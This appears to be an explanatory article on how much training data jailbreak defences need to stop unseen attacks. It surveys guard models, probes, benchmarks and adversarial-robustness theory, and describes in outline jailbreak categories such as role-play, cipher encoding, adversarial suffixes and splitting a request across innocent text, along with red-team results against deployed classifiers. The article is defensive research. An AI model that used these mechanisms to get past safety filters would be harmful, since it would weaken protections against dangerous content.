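# How many adversarial examples a safety defence needs before it stops unseen attacks

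## What is counted, and what it means to generalize

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. It is one kind of adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Much of the older research on adversarial examples is about image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too slight for a person to notice. Someone attacking a language model changes the wording of a prompt instead of pixels, and can change it as much as they like.

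Developers collect jailbreaks from users, published research and red teamers (testers they pay to attack a system), then fit a defence to the collection. Because attackers keep inventing new attacks, the defence is useful only if it also stops attacks outside the collection. Developers therefore need to know how large and varied the collection must be.

Every jailbreak has a harm topic, such as weapons or fraud, and an attack category, which is the mechanism it uses, such as role-play or encoding. The two vary independently, so a collection that covers fifty topics may contain only one attack category.

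### Where a defence can sit

The most direct place to build a defence is in the model's training. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and in adversarial training they add attacks generated against that model, with the correct response as the target. This adds no component to run, but every correction requires changing the model that customers use.

A guard model is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, that reads the prompt, the answer or both and returns a score. The operator blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Developers can retrain a guard without changing the model it protects, but the operator has to run a second model.

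A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway as it writes. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one). A guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token.

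The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic combines both. A probe runs on every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a guard model. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, but they found no single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

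### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer past the defence. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defence wrongly blocks. A defence can reach zero on the first rate by blocking every request, or on the second by blocking none.

Less extreme cases mislead too. Take a service that receives a million harmless requests and a thousand attack attempts a day, and two filters that its operator might install:

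| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful answers per day | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 50,000 | 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that were attacks | 2% | 65% |

Filter A has the lower attack success rate, but to stop 40 more attacks a day it also turns away 49,500 more legitimate users. An operator might accept that trade to block instructions for making a pathogen, but hardly anyone would accept it to block mild insults.

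Filters A and B could even be the same classifier at two thresholds, so a fair comparison holds one of the rates fixed. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of user conversations before comparing attack success rates. Indexes have the same problem, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would rank first.

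Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of a probability, which is defined only once the researcher has fixed what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test draws on, and the conditions of the attack. Those conditions include the number of tries, because the best of fifty attempts measures something different from a single attempt. They give the example of medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In practice a judge, usually another language model, applies the success criterion, and its verdicts can differ from what the criterion specifies.

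### Four kinds of unseen attack

"Unseen" covers several situations that differ greatly in difficulty, and a harmless example helps to separate them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) replaces harmful content with one forbidden word, so an answer is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple". Suppose a developer enforces that rule and has so far seen one attack, in which users write their question into a stage play and have the model answer as a character.

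The easiest test pairs a known attack with a new request. For example, the training data contains the play with a question about grapes, and the test uses the same play with a question about amethysts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran this test with six attack strategies, using separate sets of harmful requests for training and testing.

A new variant keeps the attack's mechanism but changes its form, for example by turning the stage play into a radio interview. A filter that has only learned to spot stage directions will miss the interview and will still block harmless plays. Peng and colleagues also tested variants, for instance by switching to a different code in an attack that encodes the request. They called these tests "out-of-distribution", which is easy to misread because the training data contained all six strategies. Variants were harder to stop than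 new requests. After one observed attack per strategy, their best defence cut attack success more than 240-fold on new requests and more than 15-fold on variants.

With a new attack category, the user drops role-play and writes the question in cipher. What the defence learned about plays and interviews no longer helps, so it can stop the attack only if it also learned something that both attacks share, such as what the user is trying to obtain. Stopping such an attack is out-of-category transfer. *DoubtProbe* (2026) identifies poor transfer of this kind as the main weakness of guard models, because developers fit them to curated attacks and nobody can list all possible jailbreaks in advance.

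*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's guard models performed strongly on held-out jailbreaks, some entirely novel and some designed to get round guarded systems. Because the figure pools several kinds of unseen attack, a reader cannot work out the rate for new categories from it. Cunningham and colleagues later tested this generation of classifiers and found two classes of attack that evaded it. One scattered the request across innocent-looking pieces of text, and the other disguised the answer so that it made no sense without the question.

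Finally, an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. In the schematic case, the user studies each refusal and rewords the prompt until the word appears. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. The paper distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defence from those who know that one exists and those who know its exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against attackers who do not know about it, and the paper does not claim robustness against those who know the exact rule.

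Results from Kim and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained three small models to avoid the word "purple", then trained them further on ten adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an automated search finds and adds to a question. All three models then avoided the word every time when tested on ten new suffixes of the same kind. But when the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained models, the models withstood only 8.7%, 7.7% and 0% of the attacks.

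These attackers stayed within the same category, still using suffixes but longer ones that took more searching to find. Adaptation is therefore a separate problem from novelty, and a defence can fail against an adaptive attacker even in a category that its training data covered. However, Kim and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights, which users of a hosted service do not have, so the collapse is a worst case.

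### Four things called an example

The word "example", like "unseen", is used loosely. It can mean an observed attack or a synthetic variant, which a language model writes in imitation of an observed attack. Some authors count distinct attack categories. Others count ordinary labelled data, meaning harmless requests and harmful requests stated plainly, without an attack.

Peng and colleagues describe their defence as needing one example of each strategy. For most of the models they protected, they used six observed attacks, about 6,000 synthetic variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, for a total of about 12,000 training items. By contrast, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector fitted on a small set of harmless and plainly harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks, so it is a "zero-example" defence only if attacks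 are the only examples counted.

| | Observed attacks | Attack types | Synthetic variants | Ordinary labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 6 | 6 | about 6,000 | about 6,000 harmless prompts |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | 1 | none | 2,841 questions |
| *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | none | none | none | a small set, harmless and harmful |

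The number of rows in a training file can overstate the number of different attacks it contains. Kim and colleagues took half of the training questions and attached one of their ten suffixes to each, which gives roughly 1,400 attack prompts but only ten attacks.

A result for one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. When Peng and colleagues kept one observed attack per strategy and raised the number of synthetic variants per strategy from none to 1,000, average attack success fell from 12% to about 1.3%. Kim and colleagues found that adding more ordinary questions did not eliminate the weakness to suffixes. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reached its best performance with about a quarter of the available training exchanges, and adding the rest did not improve it. None of these experiments varied the number of attack categories, so they don't show how many categories a developer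 should collect.

### Known attacks still work

In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a test of eight open-weight systems, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven harm topics. They put each request to every system in plain words and again inside jailbreaks. They built twelve attacks, sorted by mechanism, dropped one that their automated judge could not handle, and analysed the other eleven.

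Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Results varied widely by hazard, attack type and system. For violent crime, which had the lowest unsafe share without an attack, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other types stayed below 15%. Under attack, the unsafe share rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller systems but fell for three of the five larger ones.

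That last result could mean that the models are robust, that they failed to understand the disguised request, that the judge failed to understand the answer, or that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmful or not. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help detect this last problem, but the benchmark did not include any. Here as elsewhere, a low attack success rate is ambiguous without a false positive rate.

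The absolute percentages also need caution. When checked against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold on the benchmark itself, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, about twice the share Maple and colleagues found. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, and the rise under attack is better evidence that unsafe responses increased than of how much they increased.

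The rise nonetheless occurred under easy conditions. All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, each used a single prompt, and no attacker adapted to a refusal. Developers had ample opportunity to train on attacks of these types, but whether they did is not public, so an outsider cannot tell which of the eleven attacks were new to which system.

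Leading closed systems do better, though unevenly. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates a 1.4% chance that one attempt breaks the chemical weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Real attackers can try more than once, so FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the cost of a reliable jailbreak. FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions in July 2026. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

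## Why robust learning needs more data when the attack is known

Publicly known attacks may keep working because a classifier can need far more training data to withstand an attack than to do its ordinary job, even when its developer knows exactly what the attacker can do. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simplified version of image classification. It compares the sample complexity of ordinary and robust learning, meaning the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate.

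### Two clouds of data

In the main model, each input x is a list of d numbers, which stand in for the pixels of an image. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A hidden list θ, also of d numbers, describes the typical positive input, and −θ describes the typical negative one. Each input is yθ plus random noise with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so the positive inputs form a round cloud centred on θ and the negative inputs form an identical cloud centred on −θ. The learner gets n labelled inputs and must produce a rule f that labels new ones.

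Schmidt and colleagues measure two error rates:

- Standard error is the probability that f gives a new input the wrong label.
- Robust error is the probability that some permitted alteration of a new input makes f give the wrong label.

The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε in either direction. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so robust error is never lower than standard error. A rule that always outputs +1 has an error of 50% on both measures, because no change to the input can alter its output.

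The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and σ is a constant times the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, but a single labelled example is still enough for good standard accuracy. Multiplying an input by its label gives a noisy copy of θ, whichever class the input came from. The learner uses one such copy as a list of weights w. To label a new input, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products, and takes the sign of the total. The signal contributes about d to that total, while the main random part has a standard deviation of σ²√d, which at this noise level is a fixed fraction of d. If the constant in σ is small enough, the rule mislabels at most 1% of inputs.

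Robust accuracy requires more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging n noisy copies of θ brings robust error down to 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. (For ε below a quarter of 1/d^(1/4), one example is still enough.) They also proved that if n is below a smaller constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to random guessing.

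The two bounds agree apart from constants and a factor of log d, so the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d. Doubling the size of the changes an attacker can make quadruples this number, and multiplying the number of input coordinates by 100 multiplies it by 10. The lower bound holds for any type of classifier and any amount of computing power, so within this model a better network or training method cannot succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires.

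### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof of the lower bound works out what a learner can know about θ from n examples. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let z be the average of the learner's n noisy copies of θ. By Bayes' rule, the learner's best estimate of θ is m = z · n/(n + σ²), which is z pulled towards zero because the data are noisy. Judged from the examples alone, a new positive input comes from a round cloud centred on m, and a new negative input from an identical cloud centred on −m.

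Now the attacker subtracts m from every positive input and adds m to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero and cannot be told apart. Any rule the learner has chosen labels part of this single cloud +1 and the rest −1, so its error rates on the altered positives and the altered negatives add up to exactly 1, for an average of one half.

The attack is allowed only if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. With few examples, each coordinate of m has a typical size of about √n/σ, and the largest of d such values is roughly √(2 log d) times that. The shift therefore stays within the limit as long as n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). Schmidt and colleagues use a more cautious constant, 8 instead of 2. Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the lower bound. The √d factor comes from the noise, and the log d factor comes from requiring every coordinate to stay within the limit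 at once.

With few examples, the learner has only very weak evidence about each coordinate of θ, and an attacker can cancel all of it by slightly changing each coordinate of the input. More examples strengthen this evidence until an attacker limited to changes of size ε can no longer cancel it.

The shift m depends on the training examples, not on the rule the learner derived from them, so the same shift defeats every classifier trained on those examples. In this model, even an attacker who never studies the classifier or adapts to it can force the learner to use more data.

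### A worked example

In this example, inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 6, and ε = 0.25. So the noise in each coordinate is six times the signal, and the attacker can cancel at most a quarter of the signal. The learner uses the averaging rule.

The best attack on a rule of this kind is easy to find. The attacker moves each coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the correct label's score, which reduces the score by ε times the size of that coordinate's weight. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, known as the L1 norm of w. The rule still gives the correct label only if that label's score was higher than the total reduction before the attack.

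After one example, the correct label's average score is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650 across inputs. The average is therefore 2.74 standard deviations above zero, and the rule labels 99.7% of unaltered inputs correctly. But the weights are mostly noise. Their average absolute size is 4.85 instead of 1, so the L1 norm is about 48,500 and the attacker can remove about 12,100 points. That is more than the average score, so the rule labels only 28% of inputs correctly under attack, which is worse than always giving the same answer.

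Each further example reduces the noise in the weights:

| Examples | Points the attacker removes | Standard deviation of the score | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,100 | 3,650 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 8,700 | 2,600 | 99.99% | 69% |
| 3 | 7,200 | 2,200 | above 99.99% | 90% |
| 4 | 6,300 | 1,900 | above 99.99% | 97% |

These are typical values. Luck in the first example alone can move the 28% by five or six points either way.

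Judged by standard accuracy alone, one training example would seem to be enough. On unaltered inputs, the errors in the 10,000 noisy weights are random and largely cancel. The attacker changes the input so that every error counts against the correct label. With unlimited data, the weights would be exactly +1 or −1, and the attacker could remove only 2,500 points from a score of 10,000.

The example shows how the averaging rule behaves but does not illustrate the lower bound. With these numbers, the lower bound is about 0.03 examples, so it does not rule out some other rule being robust after one. The constant in the upper bound is just as loose. For the same d and ε, the bound is 400 examples, even though it assumes much less noise, while the averaging rule here gets below 1% robust error with five. The theorems therefore describe how the number of examples needed grows, but are of little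 use for calculating that number for a particular classifier.

### When a better representation replaces data

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is either +1 or −1, like a pixel that is fully white or fully black. Each feature matches the hidden pattern for its class with probability ½ + τ, so if τ is 0.1, it matches 60% of the time. As before, one example is enough for good standard accuracy when there are many features.

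Linear rules, which add up weighted features as the averaging rule does, again need many examples to be robust. When τ is about 1/d^(1/4), they need on the order of √d examples, up to a log factor, to withstand changes of about the size of τ. Against changes larger than 3τ, their robust error is at least one sixth however much data they get.

The classifier can avoid needing extra data by rounding each feature before applying its weights, to +1 if the feature is zero or above and to −1 if it is below. An attacker who can change each feature by less than 1 can turn +1 into 0.1, but rounding turns it back into +1. The weights are then applied to exactly the original input, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. With 10,000 features and τ = 0.1, no linear rule is safe against changes larger than 0.3, but the rounding rule is safe against changes of 0.99.

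The two models need the same amount of data for ordinary learning but very different amounts for robust learning, so standard accuracy is a poor guide to how much data robustness will take. In the binary model, the right representation of the input replaces about √d examples. No representation saves data this way in the first model, because its coordinates can take any value and an altered coordinate can't be told apart from an unaltered one.

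Thresholding also worked on real images when they were close to binary. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a neural network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, thresholding made no significant difference.

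### What happened with real images

Developers make image classifiers robust by adversarial training. For every training image, a search looks for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier trains on the changed image with the correct label. The usual search takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the limit ε, and repeats. Schmidt and colleagues used 10 or 20 such steps in training, depending on the dataset, and 20 in testing.

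On MNIST this gave a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the figure for the training images. On CIFAR-10 the network resisted the attack on almost all of its training images, but its robust accuracy against the same attack on test images was only 47%, compared with a standard accuracy of 87%. In the theory, this kind of gap between training and test images comes from a shortage of data. As the researchers trained on larger subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

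Those results are from 2018, and later work confirmed that data was a large part of the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling studies on CIFAR-10 that used large sets of synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose with network size and training set size, then levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from altered images that also fool people. No amount of data should fix those, because the alteration has changed what the picture shows. Poor synthetic images also limited the benefit of scale. Larger language models, by contrast, are not consistently more robust.

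The strength of the attack used in training matters at least as much. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) examines a low-compute form of adversarial training in which the search takes a single step. The limit on CIFAR-10 was the customary 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The simplest single-step method produced a network with 84.9% standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several different attacks. Knowing the set of permitted alterations did not help, because training explored that set too weakly. The paper's improved single-step method reached 42.4% under AutoAttack and 51.3% under a 50-step gradient search, a difference of about nine points due to the choice of test alone.

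Some recent work tries to make models more robust after training by letting them compute for longer before they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that read both images and text. The gain in robustness depended heavily on how close the contents of the attacked input were to the training data, so this approach still depends on what the model was trained on.

### Much of the missing data needs no labels

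A classifier can be wrong on an altered input either because it had already mislabelled the original or because the alteration changed a correct answer. Robust error is therefore at most the standard error plus the share of inputs on which some permitted alteration changes the answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, pointed out that only the standard error depends on correct labels. A developer can test whether an answer is stable by altering any input, labelled or not, and comparing the classifier's answers before and after.

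Three groups independently applied this idea to the two-cloud model in 2019. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that one labelled example is enough if the learner also has a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones. In their method, called self-training, the learner fits a first classifier to the labelled data, uses it to label the rest, and averages the inputs using their guessed labels.

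This succeeds in the worked example because a classifier trained on one labelled example is already right on 99.7% of ordinary inputs. If it labels three more inputs, all three labels are correct about 99% of the time. When they are, the average of the four examples is the same as it would be with four true labels. Robust accuracy rises from 28% to 97% without anyone labelling another input.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reached the same conclusion for a more general version of the model, in which ordinary learning may take more than one label. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding guarantee requires labelled ones, and that factor doesn't grow with d. Zhai and colleagues used a different method, which finds the direction in which the unlabelled data are most spread out and uses one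 label to decide which end is positive. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabelled inputs instead of √d, which is a hundred times as many when d is 10,000, ignoring constants.

Experiments on real images agreed with the theory. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best earlier method trained on the labelled images alone. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Training with those images' true labels added only another 0.4 points.

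Uesato and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and got a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by a first classifier, raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% the network achieved when it had all the labels. Even when the first classifier mislabelled almost half of the images, the final network was more robust than one trained on the 4,000 labelled images alone.

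The method does have limits:

- **The training must still include the attack.** When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 photographs for ordinary self-training, the network had 96.4% standard accuracy and no robustness at all.
- **Altered copies are a poor substitute for new inputs.** They also tried two popular ways of generating modified versions of the labelled images, such as covering up part of each picture. Both are known to improve standard accuracy, but neither improved robust accuracy.
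- **The extra data must be relevant.** Uesato and colleagues got better results from 200,000 web images than from 100,000, but 500,000 made the network less robust than 100,000 had, which they attribute to the larger number of off-topic pictures. In the theoretical model of Carmon and colleagues, if only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs about four times as many in total.

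### When more data makes things worse

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and more data does not always restore it, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. They used a version of the two-cloud model in which the loss is the negative of the correct label's average score and every weight has a maximum size. They measured how much worse the robust classifier does than the standard one on unaltered inputs.

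Whether more data closes the gap between the standard and robust classifiers depends on how ε compares with the signal, which is the size of the coordinates of θ. If ε is smaller than the signal, the gap first widens and later closes. With the values from the worked example, it widens for at least the first 53 examples. It widens because the standard classifier improves faster, not because the robust one gets worse. If ε is larger than the signal, the gap keeps growing however much data the learner collects.

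The robust classifier averages each coordinate over the training examples and uses it only if the average is larger than ε, because an attacker could cancel anything smaller. Suppose the true signal is below ε. With few examples, the average is noisy and often exceeds ε by chance, so the classifier uses the coordinate, which makes it more accurate on ordinary inputs. With many examples, the average settles near its true value, and the classifier correctly discards the coordinate as unsafe. More data therefore makes the classifier less accurate on inputs that nobody attacks.

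Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) showed in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that the robust classifier's own loss on unaltered inputs can rise with more data. They also describe an intermediate case, with ε slightly below the signal, in which the loss falls, rises and then falls again. In the two-cloud model, that case depends on a formula from Chen and colleagues that reverses the weight of an unsafe coordinate. Directly minimising the worst-case loss instead gives such a coordinate a weight of zero. With that correction, the intermediate case disappears from the model and the gap that Chen and colleagues calculated is half as large, but the harm from a strong attacker remains. Min and colleagues did see a similar rise and fall in simulations that counted plain errors.

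They also give an example in which pairs of points lie along a line, with a positive point just above it and a negative point just below. If the attacker can move a point further than the distance between the two, a classifier that protects a positive training point must label everything within the attacker's reach as positive, including the point's negative partner. Each new training point therefore tends to add another mistake. No classifier could protect both partners, because an altered positive can be identical to a genuine negative.

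All of these results concern performance on unaltered inputs. They do not show that more data makes a classifier easier to attack.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

In all of these theorems, the learner is given the set of permitted alterations and can generate any number of attacks from it. None of the formulas includes the number of attacks seen in advance. The quantity ε²√d counts ordinary labelled inputs, which for a jailbreak filter would be harmless requests and plainly harmful ones. It does not estimate how many jailbreaks a developer should collect, let alone how many categories of attack.

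A developer also cannot calculate the quantity for prompts. Rewording has no natural limit like ε, because there is no agreed measure of distance for telling a permitted rewording from a different request. The noise level σ has no obvious counterpart either.

The lower bound carries over in one limited sense. A learner that is not given the set of permitted alterations needs at least as many examples as one that is, because the second could always run without using the set. If robustness to a fully known attack already takes many ordinary examples, then even a defence with a complete catalogue of jailbreaks would need a large and varied set of ordinary requests to apply them to.

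In Kim and colleagues' purple experiment, training on more ordinary questions did not fix the models' weakness to suffixes. This is consistent with the theory, because the theorems assume a learner that can guard against the worst permitted change to every input, and these models trained on ten fixed suffixes. Single-step training on CIFAR-10 broke the same assumption and ended with a robust accuracy of zero. Experiments are needed to determine how much language models benefit when training keeps searching for new attacks.

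The results on unlabelled data suggest that a service handling millions of requests could use them as training material, because checking whether a filter gives the same verdict before and after a rewording takes no human labels. It does need a procedure to produce the rewordings, and the filter becomes stable only under those the procedure can produce. Most requests would also be of limited relevance, since they are nowhere near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

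The results on strong attackers correspond to false positives in a safety filter. A filter that must block everything within a wide range of each known attack will also block the harmless requests in that range, so training on more attacks can lead it to block more users.

The text counterpart of thresholding is a filter that decodes a known cipher before it checks a prompt. Decoding removes the disguise, so the filter needs no additional examples of encoded requests. Like rounding pixels, this works because the designer knew which alteration to undo. A jailbreak that uses a mechanism nobody has described is outside the set from which the learner generates its attacks, and these theorems give no reason to expect that more ordinary data would make up for this.

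## What theory says about kinds of attack never seen

More examples of known attacks do not make up for a missing category either, unless something links the known attacks to the new one. Each theorem on unseen attacks assumes such a link, and each assumption has a drawback for the developer.

### Two attacks with nothing in common

In the earlier example, a developer forbids the word "purple" and has seen users hide their question in a stage play. Training could produce either of two filters. A plain filter searches the prompt for questions whose answer is "purple". A decoding filter first deciphers any text in cipher, then runs the same search. Both correctly classify every harmless request, plain question and stage play in the training data, but only the decoding filter catches forbidden questions in cipher, and it catches every one.

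A million more stage plays would not help in choosing between the two filters, because both have an attack success rate of 0% on plays. On ciphers, the rate is 100% for one filter and 0% for the other.

The developer could insist on a filter that decodes, but that decision would require knowledge of ciphers that did not come from the plays. Blocking everything unfamiliar would also cause errors, because the same string of letters can stand for a forbidden question under one key and a crossword clue under another. Suppose two worlds have identical training data, none of it in cipher. In one world every ciphered prompt is a forbidden question, while in the other users send the same strings with the other key and every one is harmless. Training produces the same filter in both worlds, and that filter blocks some share b of the ciphered prompts. Its error on them is 1 − b in the first world and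 b in the second. The two errors add up to 1, so in at least one world the filter is wrong on at least half of the ciphered prompts, however many examples it trained on.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, found a similar contrast in real images, where a network's robustness to the attack it was trained on did not predict which new attack would succeed. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 against small changes to pixel values, and it withstood that attack on 66.65% of test images. The figure was 66.52% when the attacker could also recolour the picture, but 0.76% when the attacker could bend it slightly instead of recolouring it.

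Their framework separates the two sources of trouble. Let S be the alterations the learner trains against and T a wider set that the attacker really uses. L_S(f) and L_T(f) are the expected losses of a classifier f under each, and L̂_S(f) is its loss on the training data. Then

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

More examples shrink the right-hand bracket, which is the gap that the two-cloud theorems describe. Sampling more of S does not close the left-hand bracket, because that bracket compares two expected losses. The left-hand gap is harmless only if T lies inside S, because a classifier that withstands a broad attack also withstands every narrower attack within it.

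### When the developer can list the alterations

The most direct assumption is that the attacker will choose from a list the developer already has. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, let the attacker turn each input into any of k corrupted versions, all of which the learner can generate in training. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most of the order of

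(1/ε²) · [k·VC(H)·log^(3/2+α)(k·VC(H)) + log(1/δ)]

for any α above zero. Here ε is the error the developer will tolerate, not the size of an alteration, and δ is the probability that training fails to meet it. H is the set of classifiers the learner chooses from. Its VC dimension, VC(H), is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way, a standard measure of flexibility.

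The bound grows slightly faster than k. If the VC dimension is 1,000, going from 12 alterations to 24 multiplies the bound by about 2.2. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) cite an earlier bound of their own that depends only on the complexity of H and not on k, though for some sets of classifiers that complexity is enormous.

A long list therefore does not necessarily require more data, but the developer must have the list. In this formula, k counts altered prompts, not attack categories, so one category that can disguise a request in a thousand ways adds a thousand to k. A category missing from the list adds nothing to k, and the defence offers no protection against it.

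### When the developer can call on the attacker

Montasser and colleagues studied what a learner can do when it has no description of the permitted alterations but can query a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns a permitted alteration that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists.

Their basic algorithm calls the oracle on each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle finds a successful attack, the algorithm adds it to the data and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass with no successful attack. The number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension of H, written lit(H), which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner that corrects itself after each one. With m training examples, the algorithm needs about m·lit(H) calls, and m must be on the order of (lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε.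 The guarantee assumes that some classifier in H withstands every permitted alteration.

For example, suppose each input has a single score and the learner must pick one of 1,024 cut-offs. The VC dimension is 1, so ordinary learning is easy. The Littlestone dimension is 10, because a learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range halves that range with each mistake. Montasser and colleagues also proved a lower bound, here about five oracle calls, that holds even if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs exactly. Their proof builds a different set of alterations for each cut-off. All the sets are compatible with the same ordinary data, so the learner can tell which one applies only from the oracle's answers. If the cut-off can be any real number, no finite number of calls is enough, although the VC dimension is still 1.

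So beyond some point, ordinary data cannot replace access to the attack. The number of ordinary examples that a more elaborate algorithm in the paper needs does not depend on lit(H), but the number of calls it may need grows exponentially with the complexity of H.

The same paper has a version for a system already in use. The attacker knows the current classifier and attacks it live. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates. The total number of successful attacks never exceeds lit(H), whatever alterations the attacker uses. This bound covers categories of attack nobody has seen, but the learner updates only after an attack succeeds. In a safety filter, each success is a harmful answer that reached a user, and the developer has to notice it to learn from it.

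The ceiling is also far too high to help with large models. lit(H) can be as large as the number of bits needed to specify a classifier. For a guard model with four billion 16-bit parameters, that allows 64 billion successful attacks. Real guards surely learn faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

No developer has a perfect oracle either, because red teamers and automated searches miss some attacks. For an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues keep updating the classifier until one version has withstood a long enough run of attempts. That version will have a low error rate against the same attacker, as long as the attacker does not learn or change. A stronger attacker may succeed much more often, and Montasser and colleagues leave open when robustness to one attacker extends to another. A developer can cover several known categories of attack by calling a separate oracle for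 each, so every new category needs a person or program that can produce attacks of that kind.

### When attacks disturb the same features

Dai and colleagues assume a connection inside the classifier. They treat a network as a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a final classifier that reads those numbers. The variation V(h, N) is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input that the attack set N permits, averaged over inputs. They proved that

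L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ·σ·V(h, T)

where ρ and σ cap how sharply the loss and the final classifier respond to a change in their inputs. If an attack barely moves the features, it can barely raise the loss.

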